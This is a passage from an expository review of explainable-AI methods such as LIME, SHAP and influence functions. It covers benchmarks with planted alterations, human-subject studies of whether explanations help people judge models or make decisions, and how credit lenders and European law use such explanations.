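In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and SHAP. They took photographs of similar bird species and replaced each label with one of two chosen at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict it. They then altered every image in one class, for example by adding a watermark, blurring it or changing its brightness. A model that predicts these labels accurately must be using the alteration.

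The coin flips address a weakness in earlier tests. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a dataset in which both the animal and the background predicted the label, and found that a model could reach high accuracy using either one alone. An explanation that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct even though the test counted it as wrong.

Of the 100 models, 70 were more than 95% accurate, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered area. SHAP did best of the five methods, putting an average of 69% of its attribution on an altered area that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have put 40% there. No method came consistently close to 100%, and subtle alterations were no easier to detect than obvious ones.

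The methods often detected a watermark better than the lack of one. A model can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other class, but LIME works by hiding parts of the image, so it can't test the effect of a watermark that isn't there. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar pattern when it applied SHAP to the internal features of a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at identifying features affected by inserted text, but only 0.52 for removed text.

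In the *AttributionLab* benchmark (2023), LIME's accuracy depended on how it divided the image into patches, while Deep SHAP found the relevant pixels but often failed to identify whether they counted for or against the prediction. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) reports that some explanation methods located known shapes in test images less accurately than edge detectors did. Edge detectors do not use the model, so an explanation map that resembles their output may contain little information about the model.

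### Influence functions and word overlap

Some flaws are hard to show by highlighting words. For example, word overlap between two sentences can mislead models that judge whether one follows from the other. Overlap is a relation between the sentences, so no score for a single word can express it.

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov looked for this flaw in the training examples instead. They tested the model on 30 sentence pairs from a dataset designed to expose the flaw, which they had not planted. In that dataset, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second follows from the first in only half the pairs.

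As a first check, they retrained the model without the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction. The model's confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6 percentage points on average. Removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

They then fitted a curve to the word overlap of the training examples:

$$\text{overlap} \approx a s^2 + b s + c$$

Here $s$ is a training example's influence score. A positive $a$ means that examples with a strong influence in either direction have more overlap than examples with little influence. The average $a$ was about 0.0033 for the test pairs designed to expose the flaw and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs. It was almost the same whether the model answered yes or no, which suggests that overlap affected the model even when it answered no.

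When the researchers added "not" to the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005. The coefficient for negation words, another known spurious signal, rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

Han and colleagues warn that a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model relied on it. The curve can reveal a pattern that the single most influential example barely shows, as in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' experiment, but someone must first think to measure word overlap.

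### Suspected and unsuspected flaws

A feature attribution can help a developer locate a suspected visible flaw, such as a hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an input that contains the tag and explaining the output for the class associated with the tag. A training-data explanation can also expose a flaw that is hard to highlight, such as a blurred background or word overlap, when the input contains that flaw. But a developer who already suspects the tag can add it to some images and see whether the predictions change. The spurious score measures this change without using an explanation method.

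Explanations would therefore be most valuable when nobody suspects the flaw, but the evidence for them is weakest there. In that case, either kind of explanation can help only if the developer happens to inspect an input that contains the flaw and recognises it as one, which may be unlikely. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name always went with positive reviews and another with negative ones. Planting names in 0.3% of the training reviews lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on reviews that contained the misleading name. If the names were as rare among the reviews a developer inspected, a random sample of 100 would contain no planted names about 74% of the time.

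*Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that a highlighted feature may also be only a suppressor variable, like the weight of the clothes in the body-weight model. For instance, a hospital tag might only let the model correct for one scanner's brightness. A reassuring explanation doesn't rule out a flaw either, because a developer can build a classifier whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide a feature it relies on.

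Newer methods search for unsuspected flaws across many inputs. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the parts of audio clips that explain a classifier's decisions, have AI models describe them, and look for descriptions that recur. In tests with planted correlations, this method revealed a classifier that used laughter to detect applause.

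In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read training examples and propose suspicious patterns, such as the word "never" in a sentence. They keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, then edit sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. The method rediscovered word overlap and negation without anyone naming them in advance, but it can find only patterns that the language model proposes. The classifier BERT used nine of ten patterns in the training data, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, used six.

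## Experiments with people

A loan officer who reads an explanation might notice that the lender's model is flawed, make a better decision about one applicant, or just like having the explanation. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, and explanations that improve one often do not improve the others.

### Spotting a bad model

In 2016 LIME's developers tested whether people could tell a good text classifier from a bad one. Both classifiers decided whether a text was about Christianity or atheism, and were trained on posts from an online discussion archive. The posts contain clues, such as author names, that indicate the topic in this archive but not elsewhere. The researchers removed many of these clues by hand before training the good classifier.

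| Classifier | Accuracy on other posts from the archive | Accuracy on web pages about the same topics |
|---|---|---|
| trained with all the clues | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| trained with many clues removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Of the two classifiers, the one with higher accuracy on ordinary test data does worse in the real world. The participants were online workers who knew a little about religion but weren't machine learning experts. They compared explanations of both classifiers for up to six texts, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Most people chose correctly, both with LIME and with a simpler word-removal method, though LIME did better.

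The choice of texts mattered too. If $W_{ij}$ is the size of LIME's coefficient for word $j$ in text $i$, the researchers measured the word's overall importance $I_j$ and the value $c(V)$ of showing a set of texts $V$ as

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\bigl[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr]\, I_j$$

A text raises $c(V)$ only if its explanation contains words missing from the explanations of the texts already chosen. At each step, the method adds the text that raises $c(V)$ most, which guarantees at least 63% of the highest possible $c(V)$. Participants who saw these texts chose the right classifier more often than those who saw randomly chosen texts.

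In a second experiment, people improved the worse classifier by marking words that it shouldn't use. Ten participants each looked at ten texts, with ten words shown for each. The researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked, showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, and repeated the process once more. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants didn't know those pages existed. Everyone who marked words saw explanations, so we can't tell how well people would have done with a plain list of common words.

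The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. The researchers picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the resulting classifier labelled almost any animal in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

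| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The researchers had built this model to fail visibly. Snow is easy to see, both mistakes pointed to it, and 12 students had thought of it without help. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations. Because the students never judged a sound model, some of the fall in trust could have been a general reaction to seeing explanations.

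Adebayo and colleagues included both missing comparisons in a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on planted signals, such as a tag in the image. The researchers warned one of the two groups of participants about possible spurious signals.

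Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, TCAV results, or only the predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chose in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
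| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to clearly reject a flawed model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. But TCAV can reveal a tag only if someone has thought to test for tags.

The explanations had some effect. Participants who weren't warned rated the flawed model one point lower with any of the three methods than with predictions alone. With SmoothGrad, the flawed model's median rating was a point below the sound model's, with or without a warning. The influential images lowered the unwarned ratings of both models to 3, which looks more like general caution than detection of the flaw. The study didn't include LIME or SHAP, so it doesn't directly contradict the husky experiment, but it shows how much easier that test was.

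Even an exact explanation of a model may not be enough for people to spot its mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, in which people who could see the coefficients of a linear model of house prices still found it hard to identify its mistakes.

### Deciding with a model's help

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared LIME explanations with similar training examples. Half of their 26 participants judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half guessed from an online biography which of five professions someone had.

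Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same cases again with an AI prediction. For eight cases, LIME explained the prediction. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar training examples, each with its true answer and the AI's prediction for it. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so its accuracy in the experiment was only 62.5%.

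The table shows how often participants decided correctly. The rows for right and wrong AI predictions are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Task and cases | Alone | With LIME | With two similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Income, AI right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, AI wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Biography, all cases | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
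| Biography, AI right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biography, AI wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |

With the examples, people did better than they or the AI did alone. With LIME, their performance improved when the AI was right but worsened about as much when it was wrong. On the income task, which had only two possible answers, participants followed the AI's mistake in 32 of 39 cases with LIME and in 24 of 39 with the examples.

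This is good evidence of overreliance with LIME, but it doesn't show that LIME caused the overreliance. No participant saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, and a bare prediction might have misled people just as often. The sample was also small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The gain from examples over deciding alone had a p-value of 0.07 on the income task and 0.04 on the biographies.

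The participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of why the two explanations worked differently. One said that LIME's coloured highlights led them to scan the marked words instead of reading more of the biography. On the income task, participants gave up a correct answer in eight cases with LIME. In five cases, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they found its explanation agreeable.

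The examples also showed whether the AI had been right about similar people, which LIME doesn't show. On the income task, participants correctly overruled the AI 15 times when shown the examples, and in 11 of those cases the AI had been wrong about both examples. When the AI was right about the case itself, it was never wrong about both examples. A loan officer would have a similar reason for doubt after learning that the model had misjudged the two most similar past applicants.

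So the benefit may have come more from seeing the model's past mistakes than from the examples themselves. Participants did have to think about the comparison, because copying the nearest example's true answer would have been only 63% accurate on incomes and 60% on biographies.

### When similar examples don't help

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested far more people and got a less favourable result for explanations that use examples. 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. Each made 32 predictions and could revise them after seeing the model's predictions. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw feature importance, feature contributions, nearest neighbours or counterfactuals.

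The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. In a pilot study, 83% of people had said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. According to the summary in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), feature contributions worked best when people knew something about the subject. They met more of the researchers' three goals: helping people understand the model, notice when it is uncertain and trust it to the right degree. Someone who knows nothing about forests would struggle to judge whether a model gives elevation too much weight.

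Chen and colleagues report that examples did worse than feature-based explanations in Wang and Yin's study at helping people rely on the model appropriately, and suggest that the choice of examples was responsible. Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants couldn't see it making mistakes. They also always showed one example from each class, so one of the examples may not have been very similar to the case. Chen and colleagues' suggestion is plausible, but neither experiment varied the rule for choosing examples while keeping everything else the same.

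Cau and Spano's own experiment fits the suggestion. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with eleven features each, and paid a bonus for every correct decision. One group had no AI and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four further groups also saw an explanation:

- a chart of SHAP scores
- a rule produced by Anchors
- three counterfactuals
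- the three most similar past applications, with the AI's prediction for each.

The description of the last group mentions the AI's predictions for the similar applications but not their true outcomes. Without the outcomes, a participant can't tell whether the AI was wrong about them. These examples had no measurable effect on accuracy.

Cau and Spano had expected SHAP to help most. The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with SHAP as with no AI (p = 0.035), and about 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals (p = 0.015). Neither result met the threshold of 0.01, which they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Even a clear result would not have shown how much of the gain came from the prediction rather than the explanation. They emphasise further analyses that favoured counterfactuals, but these were exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

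The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that participants agreed with the AI. 85% of participants followed it in one case where it was confident but wrong, while only 44% followed a correct refusal it made with low confidence.

Cau and Spano also tested whether explanations work better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They divided participants at the median score on a six-question scale. The two groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. The researchers suggest the task may have been too complex for the trait to matter, since most participants had little experience with loans.

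Adebayo and colleagues cite a large image study by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021), which found feature attributions no more effective than showing people the nearest training examples. Chen and colleagues cite another image study, by Kim and co-authors, in which people followed fewer wrong predictions when they saw typical examples of each class than when they saw feature-based explanations. But the people shown examples also had to rate how similar the examples were to the image, which may have made them look more carefully.

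### Averages over many experiments

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined the results of 27 articles. Among 4,589 participants, people who had an AI's prediction and an explanation did better on average than people who decided alone. Explanations added a small gain over the prediction alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still.

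The type of explanation made no significant difference across the studies, but this doesn't show that all types work equally well in a given task. "Example-based" explanations can include both examples that reveal the model's mistakes and examples that hide them, and averaging them could conceal a real difference.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that AI predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. Participants had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations didn't significantly change it. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of participants' accuracy.

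Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. In such a study, even a meaningless explanation can improve decisions if it persuades people to follow the AI more often. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a loan officer 70%. If the officer follows the model in a random half of cases, 80% of the decisions will be right. If an explanation persuades the officer to follow the model in a random 80% of cases, the figure rises to 86%.

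In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, so persuading people to follow the AI would barely have helped. They could improve only by working out when to disagree with it. This makes the experiment a more demanding test of explanations, but an unusual one, since a lender would be unlikely to deploy a model that was wrong in three of eight cases.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 experiments with maps of the pixels that were important to an AI's decision. The maps sometimes helped people, but often made no difference or did harm. They helped less often when people had to judge the image than when they had to judge the AI. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect.

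To improve a decision, an explanation must also give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people had to detect deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations made little difference because they contained hardly any information about the right answer that people lacked. Most readers already know that "terrible" indicates a negative film review, so highlighting the word doesn't help them.

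### Liking an explanation

Chen and colleagues also asked their participants which explanation they preferred. Eleven preferred LIME, ten preferred the examples and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred LIME, seven had made better decisions with the examples. Many found LIME quicker and easier to take in, which may have contributed to worse decisions if it also led them to think less about the case.

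In Cau and Spano's experiment, participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP, although counterfactuals came closest to improving their accuracy. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants had to match scientific papers with suitable reviewers, and some saw highlights from popular explanation methods. Most of those who saw the highlights found them helpful, and the highlights made them more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse.

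Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that neither people's opinions of a system nor their results on substitute tasks predicted how well they made decisions with it. Researchers often use substitute tasks because they are easier to run than real decisions.

People sometimes perform better with the explanations they prefer. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people preferred counterfactuals to explanations that stated causes, and were also slightly better at predicting the system's decisions after seeing counterfactuals. But being able to predict a system's decisions is different from being able to judge whether they are right. For example, a loan officer could predict every output of the lender's model and still follow it when it was wrong.

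*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 studies and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their measured understanding. A lender that evaluates explanations by asking its staff whether they are helpful could therefore choose a method that makes the staff's decisions worse.

### Similar examples and influential ones

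Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin, and Cau and Spano all chose their examples by similarity, without measuring whether the examples had influenced the model's prediction. Adebayo and colleagues did use influence functions, but their participants rated a whole model and made no decisions about individual cases. These experiments therefore do not show whether influential training examples would help a loan officer decide on an application.

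The results for similar examples don't show whether influential examples would help the officer. A similar past applicant is evidence about the new applicant even if the model never learned from that record, because people with the same job and savings may well repay at similar rates. An influential record is evidence about the model, so it might help the officer notice that a prediction depends on a doubtful record. But the atypical examples that influence functions tend to favour may be a poor guide to whether this applicant will repay.

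## How organisations use these explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They concluded that the engineers who built a model were usually the ones who read its explanations. In the experiments, by contrast, people used explanations to judge a model or decide a case.

### Who reads the explanations

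About twenty interviewees were data scientists at technology and financial firms that did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and hoped explanations would help. The other thirty or so described how their organisations already used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common kind, and Shapley values were the most common form of it.

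Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples of explanations in use, six of them feature attributions. The readers were engineers in five cases, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the other three. The people affected by the decisions were not the readers in any of the eight cases.

One company analysed videos of drivers' faces. Its engineers found that a model trained to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. A feature attribution can reveal this kind of fault to someone who knows which features the model should use. But the engineers could not extend the check to 100 million video frames, because averaging maps of pixels from different frames produces nothing meaningful.

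Another company explained credit-risk models for financial institutions. Before a model went into use, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley values to see whether it relied on the features a person would use. The company had also tried LIME but found that its explanations were often counterintuitive. Organisations in the study generally relied on experts to judge whether an explanation was good. This tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. If a model relies on patient IDs, a faithful explanation will surprise a doctor. If the team responds by switching to a method whose explanations seem more sensible, the model will still rely on patient IDs.

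The credit company turned Shapley values into percentages by dividing the size of each value by the sum of all the sizes. Customer support staff could then tell someone that their age accounted for 55% of a decision, although applicants did not yet see these explanations. The table shows percentages calculated in the same way for the refused loan applicant who has a steady job but neither savings nor a long credit history.

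| Background data | Score for the job | Score for the lack of savings | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with none of the three features | +0.2 | 0 | job 100%, in favour |
| All 80 past applicants | +0.1375 | −0.1625 | savings 54%, against; job 46%, in favour |
| The 20 approved past applicants | 0 | −0.4 | savings 100%, against |

An applicant who hears only "54%" can't know that the figure depends on the comparison group.

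The interviews show what some early users did, but not how common each practice is. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in the field, and around half were academic or non-profit. The interviews also can't show whether the explanations were correct. A company may prefer Shapley values because they are easy to compute and its analysts find them sensible, but an explanation can have both qualities and still misdescribe the model.

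Even specialists can misread these tools. Harmanpreet Kaur and co-authors (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about SHAP and another interpretability tool. They found that participants trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Such users would struggle to resolve the disagreements between methods that Krishna and colleagues' interviewees reported.

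### Why few people use training-data explanations

More than half of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues asked about existing uses favoured influence functions for finding influential training examples, but only one, an insurer, had deployed them. It wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most affected their premiums, but the calculation was too slow to give customers an answer in reasonable time. When the insurer did run it, many of the influential records were outliers that mattered for every driver, rather than the similar drivers it had wanted to show. *RelatIF* reports the same problem with outliers.

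For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed six developers and four users of machine learning systems in fields such as health care and recruitment. None was familiar with training-data explanations. The researchers recruited all ten from their own network, so the result is weak evidence about practitioners in general. Even if the ten had been chosen at random and a quarter of all practitioners knew the technique, there would be a 6% chance that none of the ten did.

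This seems to conflict with the popularity of influence functions in the earlier interviews, but the samples differed. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to many researchers and professors, while the developers in Nguyen and colleagues' study mostly built standard models for customers and spent much of their time on data.

Once the developers heard about training-data explanations, they liked them as a way to improve their data. They expected the important examples to be mislabelled, unusual, or very near or very far from the model's decision boundary. One developer doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and preferred to learn about whole collections of examples. The developers also described faults that tests of training-data explanations rarely cover, such as missing values and dates that the software had read as ordinary numbers.

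The users had different needs. A doctor was interested in similar past cases for judging how far to trust a prediction, but had hardly any time to look at explanations and called a back-and-forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic". Chatbot users hoped training examples would help them ask better questions. A nearest-neighbour search might be enough for the doctor's purpose, and it would avoid the computation needed to measure the influence of training examples.

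Convenience also affects which explanations practitioners use. Two of the developers already used SHAP through a ready-made software library. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that practitioners would be more likely to adopt training-data explanations if these were as easy to run as SHAP.

### From feature scores to reasons for refusal

Credit is one area where the law requires organisations to explain decisions to the people affected. An American lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The regulator, the CFPB, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty also applies to lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately.

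The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, including the circular (CFPB, 2025). The withdrawals are not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. Either way, the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, which withdrawing guidance does not repeal.

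The regulation does not prescribe a method for finding the reasons, but the CFPB's official interpretation gives two acceptable ones for a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each answer, these shortfalls are exactly the interventional SHAP scores with the same people as background data. SHAP therefore extends a familiar practice to models that don't simply add up points.

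To turn the scores into a notice, a lender can discard the features that counted in the applicant's favour, rank the rest by size, keep up to four, and replace each with a standard phrase, such as "balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits". In the loan example, with all 80 past applicants as background, an applicant with none of the three features gets scores of −0.1375 for the job, −0.0875 for savings and 0 for credit history. The notice would list employment first and savings second, and leave out credit history.

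With more features, an unstable ranking can change the notice. Suppose ten features count against an applicant, and the fourth and fifth score −0.031 and −0.030. A rerun with other background examples could easily reverse them, giving the applicant a different fourth reason. Both notices would list factors the model used, but the lender has to state the principal reasons and could not show that it had picked the right four. The problem is worse when the leading reason changes, as it often did in Hwang and colleagues' runs on one credit dataset.

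A lender could fix the random seed so that every rerun produces the same notice, but this would not make the notice more accurate. Averaging several runs reduces the error. The lender still has to choose a comparison group, and the official interpretation allows at least two such groups.

How a lender trains its model can also affect the stability of explanations. In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit studied models trained to weigh each mistake by its cost, so a default on a large loan counts for more than one on a small loan. On four public credit datasets, these models reduced the cost of mistakes, but their SHAP and LIME explanations were significantly less stable than those of ordinary models. The effect was strongest when one outcome was much rarer than the other, which is common in lending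 because most borrowers repay. The less stable explanations are not necessarily wrong, since the models themselves may differ.

### What European law requires

The EU's GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22) did not require any particular method of explanation. The court suggested that a firm might explain how different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can find by querying its model.

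The ruling covers the customer's own data, but not the records a model learned from. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. A list of the past borrowers whose records most influenced a decision would reveal other people's data. So an applicant whose refusal depends on a past borrower's wrongly recorded default has no obvious way to find out. The GDPR lets the past borrower correct the record, but that person has no reason to know that the error led to someone else being refused a loan.

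Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention explanation methods or training data.

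Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, this may limit its practical effect. It could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help, because the GDPR's rules mainly cover decisions made without human involvement.

On the wording of the law, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems from that date to 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the uses affected, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

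An applicant might still struggle to use it. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its model does not yet count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices, so a lender could use it to resist a request about an existing credit model even after December 2027.

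### Shapley values in a study of cancer trials

Researchers also use Shapley values to draw scientific conclusions. Ruishan Liu and co-authors did this in a cancer-trial study that Bilodeau and colleagues question. The players are the rules that determine which patients can join a trial. They divide the trial's hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of two groups of patients. Liu and co-authors took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on this ratio.

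A Shapley value of zero does not show this, because it is an average. Suppose a trial has two possible rules:

| Rules applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| both | 0.80 |

Adding rule A first lowers the ratio by 0.10 and adding it second raises the ratio by 0.10, so the rule's Shapley value is zero. But if a trial applied both rules and then dropped A, its ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.70.

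The impossibility theorem assumes features that can vary continuously, while a trial either applies a rule or doesn't, so the theorem does not directly settle this case. The example with two rules shows only that the inference can fail, and the study's conclusion may still be true. Recalculating the hazard ratio without the rule, while keeping all the others the trial would apply, would test that conclusion directly.
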